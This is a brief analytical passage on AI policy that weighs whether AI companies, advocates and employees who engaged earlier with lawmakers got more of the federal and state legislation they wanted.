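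**The evidence is mixed on whether groups that engaged earlier got more of what they wanted.** OpenAI and Anthropic had both spent years building relationships in Washington. Both said they wanted a federal law, and that early work was not enough to get one passed, though they did get an accord that left them free of binding federal duties. Companies that wanted state laws overridden were further from that goal by December. Advocates got bills that contained much of what their September letter asked for, but introducing a bill takes legislators little effort. The employees who signed the July statement organised publicly only after the breach, and they too got a bill written in response, so starting late did not keep them from being heard.
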